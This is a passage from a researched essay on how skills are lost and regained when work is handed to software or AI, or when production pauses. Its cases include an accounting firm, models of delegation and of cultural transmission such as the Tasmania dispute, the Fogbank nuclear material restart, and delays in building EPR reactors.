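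By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One said the process made sense to her and she no longer had to check the instructions all the time. But the work was still slow. An accountant who had handled fixed assets as a sideline now spent most of her time on them, and the firm later tried to automate the repetitive parts again.

It is hard to say how far the skill came back, because Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on interviews and nobody tested the accountants before, during or after. Only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss at first hand. According to the 2018 report, at least one of those four had no skill to lose, because she had never done the work without the program. The length of the reliance is also uncertain. The 2018 report says the firm used the software for over a decade, while the 2023 paper says seven years.

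*AI Debris* relies on this case for its claim that skill doesn't return when an organisation withdraws a system. The case supports that claim, but it also suggests that skill can return within a couple of years if the organisation insists on it. The paper's other two examples add little evidence. It accepts that nobody has documented how Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool affected recruiters' judgment, and the documented damage from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was to families and to trust in government.

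AccComp was also lucky that knowledge of the work had survived. The vendor still employed experts, who kept the firm out of trouble while its own staff learned. The head of the unit and the team leader had both done the work by hand, the old program's records were still readable, and the chamber of commerce still taught the subject. The firm had lost expertise that others in the country still had. If every accounting firm had relied on such software for forty years, the vendor's experts might have lacked it too.

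### Who learns from whom

AccComp's newer accountants worked in the same team as an experienced colleague but didn't learn the difficult parts of her work because, with the software, they had no reason to do it together. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models a related problem across a whole economy. In the model, automation can change whom young workers learn from, even if they all keep their jobs.

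In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Production requires one expert and routine tasks, some of which machines can do and some of which need novices. Each novice works for one expert, learns that expert's tacit knowledge and starts the next period exactly as skilled as that expert. Experts differ in skill, and the least skilled produce nothing because hiring novices would be unprofitable.

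As a made-up example, suppose there are 1,200 experts and 1,200 novices, and each working expert needs four novices. The best 300 experts then employ all the novices, so the whole next generation learns from the top quarter of experts. If machines take over some routine tasks and each expert needs only three novices, the best 300 experts let 300 novices go. Those novices are hired by another 100 experts, who previously weren't good enough to make hiring worthwhile.

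Output rises at once, because machines do the automated tasks better and 400 experts are producing instead of 300. All 1,200 novices still have jobs, but a quarter of them now learn from experts who used to teach nobody. In the next period, those novices pass on what they learned, so the best practice spreads more slowly and growth falls.

In the model, novices can't prevent this by paying the best experts to train them, because they have no savings and no bank will lend against knowledge it could never repossess. All they can offer in return for training is their labour, at most by working for nothing, and automation makes that labour less valuable. The best experts have no reason to consider the future income of the people they no longer train, so the loss to later generations can outweigh the immediate gain.

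Ide also describes an opposing effect. If automation saves experts time on supervision, they may be able to run more projects at once. If our 300 experts could each run two projects with three novices per project, each would employ six novices instead of four, and the best practice would spread faster than before. Technologies that create new tasks for novices also raise growth. In the model, whether AI slows the spread of expertise therefore depends on how many novices the best experts end up teaching.

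The model makes strong assumptions. Real novices don't become copies of their mentors, and they also learn from books, colleagues and their own mistakes. The model also describes slower growth rather than disappearance, because its best experts always teach somebody, as some routine tasks always need a novice. If machines could do all of those tasks, nobody would have to work beside an expert, and this way of passing on tacit knowledge would stop.

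### Are entry-level jobs disappearing?

Ide cites several studies from 2024 to 2026, the latest by Atkinson and Yamco, that compare employment across age groups and occupations. They suggest that junior workers have done worse than others in occupations more exposed to AI. Ide takes this as a sign that AI is displacing some junior labour, though he calls the evidence preliminary. He also mentions anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them, as his model would predict.

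Other explanations are possible. Software companies and other employers with many jobs exposed to AI hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back as interest rates rose. A firm that wants to shrink without dismissing anyone usually stops recruiting beginners. Some of the decline may also be temporary. In a model by Friebel and colleagues (2026), which Ide cites, AI changes how many juniors firms want for each senior. Firms freeze hiring while they adjust, and the number of juniors then rises and falls for a while.

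Studies of employment by age cannot show whether expertise is at risk, because novices could all have jobs and still be learning from worse mentors. Ide points out that the existing studies don't follow displaced juniors to their next employer, and he wants researchers to track which firms and mentors they end up with.

The cause of the hiring slump may matter less for expertise than for the argument about AI. Earlier research that Ide cites found that people who start work in a weak labour market, or when large firms happen to be hiring less, end up in different first jobs, with lasting effects on their earnings and skills. A graduate who can't get into a leading firm because of interest rates rather than AI still loses the chance to learn from its experts.

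## Is there a point past which lost skill cannot regenerate?

A skill that weakens with each generation takes longer to rebuild, but people may still be able to rebuild it. A recovery threshold, a level of loss beyond which the skill never returns, would be worse. The rebuilding time *R* would be infinite, so it wouldn't matter how long people could endure without the skill. Two mathematical models contain thresholds of roughly this kind. In one, the outcome depends on how capable AI is and how much work people give it. In the other, which an anthropologist devised to explain the loss of tools in prehistoric Tasmania, the outcome depends on how many people are learning.

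### A model of capability and delegation

In *The enrichment paradox*, the engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han describe a society with two quantities. Human capability, *H*, runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full competence). Delegation, *D*, is the share of the work that people hand to AI. Capability changes at the rate

*a*(*H* + *e*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *fHD*

The part of the equation before the minus sign is learning. Its speed depends on the learning rate *a*, and people learn only from the share of the work they still do themselves, 1 − *D*. They learn slowly when they know little, because they build new skill on old, and slowly again near full competence, because little is left to learn. The small number *e*, normally 0.01, represents their ability to relearn from nothing through education or training. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which grows with the forgetting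 rate *f* and with delegation.

Delegation changes at the rate

*g*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *sD*²(1 − *D*)

where *K* is the capability of AI on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, and *g* measures how strongly they respond to the difference. They also imitate each other, and *s* measures that social pressure.

People who delegate lose skill, which widens the AI's lead and gives them more reason to delegate. The society can settle in one of two states. The independent state, in which people have full capability and delegate nothing (*H* = 1, *D* = 0), is stable as long as *K* is below 1. The dependent state, in which they have no capability and delegate everything (*H* = 0, *D* = 1), is always stable. A society that starts in between drifts towards one or the other.

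Park, Kim and Han claim that human capability collapses once AI capability (*K*) passes a critical threshold of about 0.85. In their simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, average human capability at the end was above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but only 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and 0.16 when *K* was 0.90.

In the equations, the independent state doesn't disappear until *K* reaches 1. Park, Kim and Han attribute the earlier collapse in the simulation to chance fluctuations that push people towards dependence. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their work, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the start. A more skilled society might stay independent even with a better AI.

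Park, Kim and Han also estimate *K* for real systems by dividing AI scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by expert scores. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, which would mean the world passed the threshold more than three years ago. But they call these values upper bounds, and a system can pass a medical exam without being able to do a doctor's job.

### Is dependence irreversible?

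Park, Kim and Han write that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They calculate that people who start with no capability and stop using AI altogether would take about 2,000 time units to regain half of full capability.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. When *D* is zero there is no forgetting, and capability grows at *a*(*H* + *e*)(1 − *H*). With the baseline learning rate of 0.05, it starts at only 0.0005 per time unit. The figure of 2,000 is 1 divided by this starting rate, as if learning never sped up. But by the time capability reaches 0.1, people are learning about ten times as fast as at the start. Solving the equation gives the time from nothing to half of full capability as

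ln(2 + 1/*e*) / (*a*(1 + *e*))

which is about 92 time units. Because of the logarithm, even a drastic cut in *e* adds fairly little:

| Ability to relearn from nothing (*e*) | Time units to reach half of full capability |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.001 | 138 |
| 0.000001 | 276 |

The paper's sensitivity analysis gives 28.0 time units when *e* is 0.25 and 77.8 when *e* is 0.01. These are almost exactly the values the equation gives if people start at a capability of 0.01 instead of zero.

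The claim about a decade of delegation fails even if *e* is zero. Under complete delegation, capability shrinks by the same proportion in each time unit, so it becomes tiny but never reaches zero. If people then stop delegating, they return to half of full capability in at most *f*/*a* times the length of the delegation, where *f* is the rate of forgetting and *a* is the rate of learning. At the baseline rates, with *f* at 0.03, that recovery would take at most six years after a decade of delegation. At the rates that Park, Kim and Han fitted to school mathematics scores, it would take about three. For it to take two centuries, people would have to forget at least twenty times as fast as they learn. That might be true of some skills, but the paper offers no evidence of one.

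A real skill can fall to zero when the last person who has it dies. If *e* is also zero, capability in the equation stays at zero forever. Otherwise, a loss lasts only if people keep delegating.

This can happen even if people don't delegate everything. When they know almost nothing, they learn faster than they forget only if *D* is below *a*/(*a* + *f*), which is 62.5% at the baseline rates. If they held delegation at 50%, their capability would climb to about 0.41. At 75% it would stay near 0.01, although they were doing a quarter of the work themselves. In the model, delegation also keeps rising, because any useful AI is better than people who know nothing. Nobody in the model decides to take the work back, so something outside it would have to make them do so.

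The simulations include two such outside forces. When *K* is 0.9, making people do 20% of tasks unaided raises their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and 40% raises it to 0.53. In a separate set of runs, AI that fails a quarter of the time leaves their capability at 0.35, compared with 0.13 if it never fails.

All these numbers come from a weakly calibrated model. Park, Kim and Han fitted the forgetting rate to separate studies of pupils, doctors, pilots and drivers using satellite navigation. Each fit used a single measured decline, which the model was bound to match. They treated a 38% failure rate among pilots on a test as a 38% loss of capability, and a correlation between satellite navigation use and poorer spatial memory as a decline of about 30%. They did not measure the learning rate in any of these cases, although halving it would double the recovery time.

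Park, Kim and Han's fit to 102 school mathematics scores from 15 countries is a better test of the model, but it measures delegation by internet adoption, and none of the countries gave up the internet. They also cite pupils who used a tutoring version of GPT-4 as an example of recovery, but those pupils had not declined. They accept that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

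### A model of imperfect copying

Nobody in that model needs a teacher, and a thousand people relearn no faster than ten. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) instead models people who learn by copying each other and can lose a skill even though they all keep practising it.

In this model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most of them do worse than that person, and *m* is the typical shortfall. Their results also vary, by an amount *v*, so a few lucky or inventive learners may do better than the person they copied. The best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The average skill changes in each generation by

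−*m* + *v*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses for the learners' results. A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally good, which is why ln *N* counts in favour of the skill. The average rises only if the number of learners is greater than

exp(*m*/*v* − 0.577)

where exp is the exponential function. If the typical shortfall is 5 times the variation, the skill needs about 83 learners. If it is 8 times the variation, the skill needs about 1,670. Harder skills therefore need far more learners, and a shrinking population should lose them first.

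Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, gives the example of a grandmaster archer who scores 150 and trains a class of novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. Here *m* is 120 and *v* is 20, so the critical number of students is about 227. In a class of 1,000, the best student would score about 180 on average, which is higher than the grandmaster's score. In a class of ten, the best student would average about 88. If that student then taught another class of ten, the best of them would average about 25.

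A decline below this threshold can be reversed. If the number of learners rises above the critical number again, the average skill starts to rise from whatever level it has reached. Henrich expects a declining skill to settle at a simpler version that the remaining learners can copy well enough. Individuals may still reinvent the better version occasionally, but it disappears again because too few people copy them. So one team that works out how to do something unaided hasn't restored the skill to its society.

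### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. At Rocky Cape, Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits a model in which only the harder skills decline.

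Henrich estimates that about 800 of the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians were potential learners of any given skill. A group that size could, by his formula, sustain skills with a ratio of *m* to *v* of up to about 7.3. But nobody had measured this ratio for bone tools or nets, so we cannot tell from the formula whether they were above the limit. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate the ratio by experiment.

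In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read objected to the model partly because learners scattered across an island could not all find and copy the best person on it. Henrich replied that this would make losses more likely, since people who can copy only the best person nearby in effect belong to a smaller population. His reply works only if people choose teachers by skill, even when they have to settle for a local one.

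*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) makes this stronger objection. In simulations, the link between population and skill disappears when everyone copies the most common behaviour, or when children learn only from a parent of the same sex. Several studies of small societies suggest that children do learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had already considered the case in which people learn partly from their parents and partly from the best practitioner. Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical number of learners stays the same. The disagreement is therefore about whether people learn anything from someone they chose for their skill. Trainee surgeons presumably do, so the objection is weaker for modern professions than for prehistoric hunters.

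Vaesen and colleagues also point out that the model treats skill as fixed once someone has copied it, but people improve with practice. A shrinking population could therefore keep a skill by spending more time on it. Read had argued that practice takes time from other things, so Tasmanians might sensibly have settled for simpler tools. Henrich answered that if nobody on the island threw boomerangs, nobody could know how long it would take to learn. People who want to take back work from AI after several generations could have the same difficulty, and might give up on a skill they could have learned in only a few years.

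Read's other explanation was climate. To test it, Henrich scored foraging peoples on the number of parts in their most complex tools and used temperature to predict the scores. Tasmania's predicted score was 27.4 and its actual score was 7, making it the only clear outlier. Two other isolated island peoples also scored below their predictions. The Andaman islanders scored well above theirs, and Henrich suggested they had been in contact with Asia, while admitting that there was "not much to go on". Henrich's explanation is hard to refute because he can adjust it in this way after seeing the scores.

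Researchers also dispute the archaeological evidence for the losses. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making things that were harder to produce, such as woven baskets. Vaesen and colleagues include seaworthy bark canoes among these, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming. If bone points were the only loss, Tasmania is a poor example of a society losing its hardest skills.

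Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and six of them found no effect of population. But Collard, one of the critics, had found an effect in a 2013 study with Ruttle and colleagues, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*. Across 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. However, people in larger societies also tend to specialise, which gives each of them more practice at fewer tasks and could produce the same result.

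An experiment with paper planes went against the prediction. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who could study one earlier plane built planes that flew further over successive generations, while people who could study two or four made no progress, perhaps because they had too much to remember. However, paper planes are so easy that people working alone improved about as much as those who studied one plane, and Henrich's model predicts losses only for skills that are hard to copy.

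This is weak evidence that a shrinking population destroyed skills in Tasmania. The model's reasoning is still sound for a skill that people copy badly and learn from the best practitioners they can find. Specialisation may make the problem worse, because only a small part of a modern population learns any one profession. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work by Ben-Oren and colleagues in which specialisation increases the number of skills a population has, but can make those skills less resilient when the population shrinks.

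### When a threshold would be real

The clearest threshold is the loss of the last teacher, provided that nobody can learn the skill from records or work it out again. Suppose ten experts remain, each trains two novices every five years, and those novices then teach at the same rate. If nobody retires, there will be more than 7,000 experts after 30 years. Starting with one expert would delay this by only about ten years. If no experts remained, people would have to reinvent the skill, which could take any length of time.

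This example assumes that every novice becomes as good as their teacher. If they copy imperfectly, the risk is greatest in the first few rounds, because ten experts would have only twenty novices, far fewer than the 83 needed for even the easier of the two skills in Henrich's model. A society could recruit more learners, but it might do better to improve the teaching. Reducing learners' typical shortfall from 8 times the variation to 5 times would cut the number needed from about 1,670 to 83. Practice, good records and experts who correct mistakes could all help reduce the shortfall, so people can lower the threshold. Henrich also mentions the Banks Islanders in the Pacific, who lost the ability to build canoes but had partly regained it by the mid-nineteenth century.

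People might also have teachers and willing learners but be unable to stop delegating. In the model by Park, Kim and Han, this alone makes the loss last, even though people would recover if they took back enough of the work. Beginners would do that work worse than the AI for years. A hospital that gave it to them would get poorer results while they learned, and it could lose patients to hospitals that kept using AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about such competition, people could depend on AI for generations for a skill they could have relearned in ten years.

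## What happened when weapons makers tried to restart production?

In 1995, two sociologists argued that a country could forget how to make nuclear weapons altogether. Five years later, the United States began a programme to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines. One of the materials it needed was last made in the 1980s, and nearly everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. Government auditors later recorded how long it took to regain the skill and what went wrong.

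### The argument about uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to the common view. They accepted that the written knowledge would stay public, but designers and builders also rely on tacit knowledge, which dies with them unless they pass it on. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, suggests that this knowledge might vanish after a long enough break, "say, two generations". A country could still build nuclear weapons after that, but it would have to reinvent them rather than simply copy the surviving drawings, instructions and examples.

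The figure of two generations is a guess, but there is better evidence that tacit knowledge matters. Some of it comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. By early 1943, physicists had worked out the idea of an atomic bomb in some detail, and Eugene Wigner warned a friend not to join the new laboratory because its job would be too easy. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of this growth came from a decision to process more material on site, but many practical jobs had also turned out to be harder than they looked. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples. When the work moved into a branch of physics that the team knew less well, they approached it too formally and mathematically. They reportedly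 got most of their intuitive understanding from conversations with a visiting British expert, Geoffrey Taylor.

So the first builders of the bomb needed more than written physics. But MacKenzie concedes that anyone reinventing it would know roughly how hard the task was. Los Alamos also finished in little more than two years, though with perhaps the most talented group of physicists ever assembled for one project. If reinvention always took so little time, most societies could wait for it.

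MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers there use enormous computer programs, but they insisted that these did not remove the need for human judgment. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen, and falling fast. Designers have an interest in saying that nobody can replace them, so their word is not conclusive. But MacKenzie also points out that nuclear tests used to show whether a designer's judgment was any good, and the United States stopped testing in 1992. Later designers have had to work without that feedback, which makes it hard to develop good judgment.

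The remaining evidence comes from Soviet and British attempts to copy the American bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. The Soviet designers were among the best physicists in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Several British scientists had worked on the original bomb, but Britain also took longer than the Americans had, and its design ended up significantly different.

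Neither case isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have been slow even with perfect instructions. The British case doesn't fit a simple version of the argument, because Britain had people with first-hand experience and still didn't save time. Personal contact worked better in Collins's laser study, but a single laboratory could build a laser. The few British scientists had each worked on only part of a project with thousands of staff, so they could not bring home all the knowledge it involved.

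MacKenzie adds that some of the tacit knowledge could come from civilian nuclear power or other military work, and that he and Spinardi could not rule out simpler routes to a crude weapon. A country that gave up only its nuclear weapons would still have these related skills, but one that had handed most of its skilled work to AI might not.

MacKenzie and Spinardi wanted nuclear disarmament, and their argument suited them because it made disarmament look more durable. But people have also used its premise, that weapons expertise can be lost, to criticise plans for disarmament. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* discusses "virtual deterrence", the idea that disarmed states could deter each other by being able to rearm quickly. It quotes a paper by the analyst Ford, who doubts the idea because weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after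 a long absence".

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) broadens the argument by treating a weapons programme as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. In Ritchie's view, making disarmament as irreversible as possible means letting the whole network break down, and the erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of that. If he is right, a country that wanted to restart its programme would have to rebuild much more than know-how.

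### Fogbank

The W76 needed a material code-named Fogbank, whose composition is secret. The effort to make it again is unusually well documented because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated the delay. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, recognised from the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks. The agency had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s. The production plant had shut in the 1990s, leaving only a pilot plant with a few machines for making test quantities.

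The NNSA planned to open a new plant at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, workers would practise in the pilot plant, and scientists would look for a substitute that was easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year late. Work in the pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, then stopped because the NNSA moved the money to other weapons. Work resumed in 2004, and staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the material's quality, but they got less practice than the agency had planned.

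The NNSA dropped the search for a substitute almost immediately. Computer models were not yet good enough to show that a new material would work exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred the original because it had worked in nuclear tests. The agency was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. But its review of an earlier project to refurbish the W87 warhead found that assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again" were often wrong. That project ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, partly because the NNSA had to restart deteriorated production sites and train technicians.

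In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for its laboratories and factories. It still missed its September 2007 deadline for the first refurbished warhead, which it completed in September 2008.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explains what went wrong. The old purification process left behind an impurity that a later step depended on. Nobody had known this, so nobody had written it down, tested for it or controlled it. The new plant purified the material more thoroughly, which made the product worse. Once investigators traced the problem to the impurity, the makers worked out how much they needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

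The new team therefore understood the process better than the people who invented it. Calling back the retired workers might not have solved the problem, since they couldn't have explained a cause they had never noticed. The original scientists had run into similar failures. The Fogbank case is an example of the unnoticed habits on Collins's list, which later science can sometimes explain.

The episode also shows the danger of improving a process before you understand it. If the NNSA had been able to repeat the old procedure exactly, with its inferior purification, the material might have worked without anyone knowing why. People who take back a skill after decades will rarely be able to repeat the old process exactly, because suppliers, equipment and safety rules will have changed.

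The Fogbank problems cost the NNSA $69 million more than planned, but only $22 million of that went on fixing production. Another $23 million paid for a renewed search for a substitute, and $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby while it waited for parts. The standby cost included keeping technicians in practice. The $69 million excludes the planned cost of the new plant, but it was still small compared with the cost of the whole programme, which estimates put at between $2.1 billion and $6.2 billion.

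The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads and put off the exchange by a year, from April 2008 to April 2009, but it always had warheads. The time it could wait, *E*, was comfortably longer than the rebuilding time, *R*.

### Lost knowledge or bad management?

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected when a newspaper reporter treated the delay as evidence that the NNSA was losing technical expertise. It argued that GAO had found terrible mismanagement, not a lack of expertise.

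Much of what GAO found supports this. The NNSA allowed no time for delays in its schedule for building the plant. The agency and its contractor disagreed about which safety guidelines applied, and the agency imposed stricter ones late in the project. The manager responsible for the warhead had no authority over construction of the plant it depended on. GAO points out that the plant and the warhead were delayed by almost exactly the same amount of time. Relearning also seems to have taken only a little longer than planned, since the agency had allowed two years and completed the first warhead about two and a half years after the plant opened.

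But GAO also states that the NNSA had lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank and lacked the necessary expertise and facilities. With better managers, the agency would probably have started on time, but it would still have needed a new plant and a long period of trial production. Lost skill may even explain some of the bad management. The Fogbank plant was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and GAO says that a lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety guidelines made problems more likely. An organisation that stops making something for long enough can also lose the skills needed to build a factory for it. Lost skill does not explain the decision to take money away from the pilot plant, which was a bad choice.

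Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further than the Center and takes the Los Alamos article as proof that the NNSA only had to give Fogbank some emphasis. Code Blue is evidence against this, because the agency gave Fogbank a great deal of emphasis and still missed its deadline. The work depended on finding the impurity, and no one could predict how long that would take.

The group also says that people cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to build new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. In a separate article, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suspected that Senator Kyl, who wanted new weapons and facilities, planned to make the same argument. Many people who discussed Fogbank therefore had a reason to exaggerate or downplay the loss. Los Alamos had its own reason to present the episode as a recovery of lost knowledge. GAO had less at stake, and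 it describes both a real loss and an avoidable delay.

### A material that the NNSA could not replace

The NNSA had similar trouble with the B61, a bomb carried by aircraft, and this time it never got production going. It planned to reuse a critical material from the old bombs, so it left little time for development. Tests then showed that the old material didn't work properly under certain conditions. The agency tried to develop a better material, which added $11 million to the cost of the programme, but it couldn't make one that met the requirements.

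The government rescued the programme by lowering its demands. The old material had failed under conditions set by a 1960s military requirement. That requirement no longer matched how the armed forces would use the bomb, and the military changed it in 2006. The NNSA could then reuse the old material, but it had stopped manufacturing it and didn't have enough, so it found more in other B61 bombs that were leaving service. The government had also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. The NNSA finished on schedule in November 2008, but each bomb cost almost twice as much as planned, and the bombs still didn't meet all of the programme's objectives.

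This was a weaker recovery than in the Fogbank case, because the NNSA kept the bomb in service only at a smaller scale and partly by using up what its predecessors had made. Old stocks don't shorten *R*, but they lengthen *E*, which may be enough if people use the extra time to relearn the skill.

The NNSA was trying to invent something better than the old material, so this was not quite a failure to relearn. But it is a reason not to assume that people can always find a substitute for a lost technique. Poor communication can also prolong such work. The NNSA spent years trying to meet a requirement that nobody needed, because the military took two years to tell the agency that the requirement was obsolete and another two to change it.

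### Plutonium pits

A much larger restart is under way at Los Alamos, which is preparing to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. The United States stopped designing, building and testing new warheads after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and let a highly skilled workforce dwindle. Time reported during the Biden administration that the government had already spent around $5 billion overhauling ageing facilities and was giving the laboratory $4.6 billion in a single year, 130% more than five years earlier. The laboratory had a record 17,273 employees and was recruiting nationwide.

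The break in making new warheads had lasted three decades by then, most of a career but well short of MacKenzie's two generations. Someone who was 30 when production stopped could still have been available to teach, although many older colleagues could not have been.

These sums pay for buildings, lathes and furnaces, and the annual budget and staff numbers cover everything Los Alamos does, so they don't measure the cost of lost know-how. But the spending on facilities alone is more than 200 times what the NNSA spent solving the Fogbank production problems. The comparison is rough, since the Fogbank figure excludes the new plant, but it suggests that rediscovering a procedure can cost much less than the rest of a restart. A country that wanted to take back work from AI might likewise spend more on training places, workshops and salaries than on finding out how people used to do the work.

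### What the makers still had

The Fogbank team succeeded with almost none of the original staff, but it could draw on people with related skills at three weapons design laboratories and four production sites. It had to recover one process, whereas the Soviet designers had to develop a whole range of practical skills from scratch. How much each team had to recover or create probably explains more of the difference in difficulty than the number of surviving experts does. Britain had experts but still struggled, because it also had to rebuild most of what surrounded them.

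Records were of limited help. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb, but Soviet designers still needed four years to build one. The NNSA had few records of Fogbank, and even a full set would have left out the importance of the impurity, because nobody knew about it at the time. Full records might still have shown how the original team purified the material, which could have helped investigators find the cause sooner. Los Alamos now has a division that manages the records of decades of weapons research, design and testing (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

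A surviving sample can reveal what its makers never wrote down. The old W76 warheads still contained Fogbank from the 1980s that was known to work, so the new team could in principle compare its own product with it. Most of the skills people are now handing to AI don't leave behind a sample like this. An old medical scan and its report show what a doctor concluded, but not what the doctor looked at or ruled out.

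The makers' biggest handicap may have been that they couldn't test the whole weapon. They could check a batch of Fogbank, which is how they learned it was bad. But without nuclear tests they couldn't show directly that a changed warhead would work, so the Navy was reluctant to accept a substitute. With the B61, the NNSA assumed its computer models were good enough for the physical tests to succeed the first time, but some failed. The Air Force and reviewers from another laboratory recommended a delay, but the agency went ahead with full production and did more tests later.

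Better science made up for part of this handicap. By 2007 computer models had improved enough for scientists to assess a substitute for Fogbank with more confidence, and the NNSA planned to certify one by the end of 2009. During the break in production, scientists had learned more about how to replace the old material even as knowledge of how to make it decayed. MacKenzie and Spinardi give too little weight to this possibility, which depends on people continuing to do the related science themselves, as the staff of the weapons laboratories had.

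## What did long gaps in building reactors and submarines cost?

A country that goes back to building nuclear reactors or submarines has to recover hundreds of processes at once, not just one as the Fogbank team did, because each project takes thousands of people and many suppliers. These projects are also easier to judge than secret weapons work, since the builders announce a price and a finishing date at the start. France and Britain have both restarted after long gaps, and the work took years longer and cost far more than planned. Lost skill is one explanation, but new designs, changing regulation, unfinished drawings and bad contracts also make projects late and expensive.

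### One reactor design, four projects

The most useful comparison is between projects to build the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), a large reactor that French and German engineers designed in the 1990s. Companies have built or are building EPRs at Olkiluoto in Finland, Flamanville in France, Taishan in China and Hinkley Point in England. In 2019 EDF, the French electricity company building Flamanville 3, asked Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out why the project had gone so badly. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019) draws on EDF's internal documents and about seventy interviews, and compares Flamanville with the Finnish and Chinese projects.

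| Reactor | Gap before it | Planned construction time | Actual time or forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olkiluoto 3 | 14 years between European starts | 48 months | 177 months (2019 forecast) |
| Flamanville 3 | 16 years between French starts | 54 months | over 180 months (2019 forecast) |
| Taishan 1 and 2 | none | 52 months | 110 and 113 months |
| Hinkley Point C, first reactor | no British plant built since the 1990s | 84 months | 133–144 months (2026 forecast) |

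The Hinkley figures start in December 2018, when, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF announces Hinkley Point C delay and rise in project cost*, construction began. EDF had promised electricity by the end of 2025 and now expects it in 2030.

Costs rose too. In 2006, EDF expected Flamanville 3 to cost €3.3 billion; by October 2019, it expected €12.4 billion. The two Taishan reactors together cost about as much as Flamanville 3 alone, but still went about 60% over budget. According to BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026), the estimate for Hinkley's two reactors has risen from £18 billion in 2016 to £35 billion.

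Some of these overruns look worse than they are because the plans were unrealistic. EDF planned to build Flamanville 3 in 54 months, but Chooz B1, the first reactor of its previous series, had taken 142 months to be ready for fuel, and Civaux 2, the last, had taken 98. EDF may not have hurried with either, since it had more power stations than it needed. But Paluel 1, an earlier reactor that EDF had no reason to delay, took 100 months. The forecast time for Flamanville 3 was more than three times the planned time, but only about 1.8 times what Paluel 1 took when French builders were in practice.

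France went only about eight years without a reactor under construction, since work on Civaux 2 lasted until 1999. But each trade waited longer between reactors. The people who poured the foundations of Civaux 2 in 1991 had no more reactor foundations to pour in France until December 2007.

EDF knew that its skills were at risk when it decided to build Flamanville 3. It didn't need more electricity, but it wanted to keep the industry competent until around 2020, when it expected to start replacing its older reactors. Much of that competence had already been lost by the time EDF acted.

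### Welders, inspectors and impossible specifications

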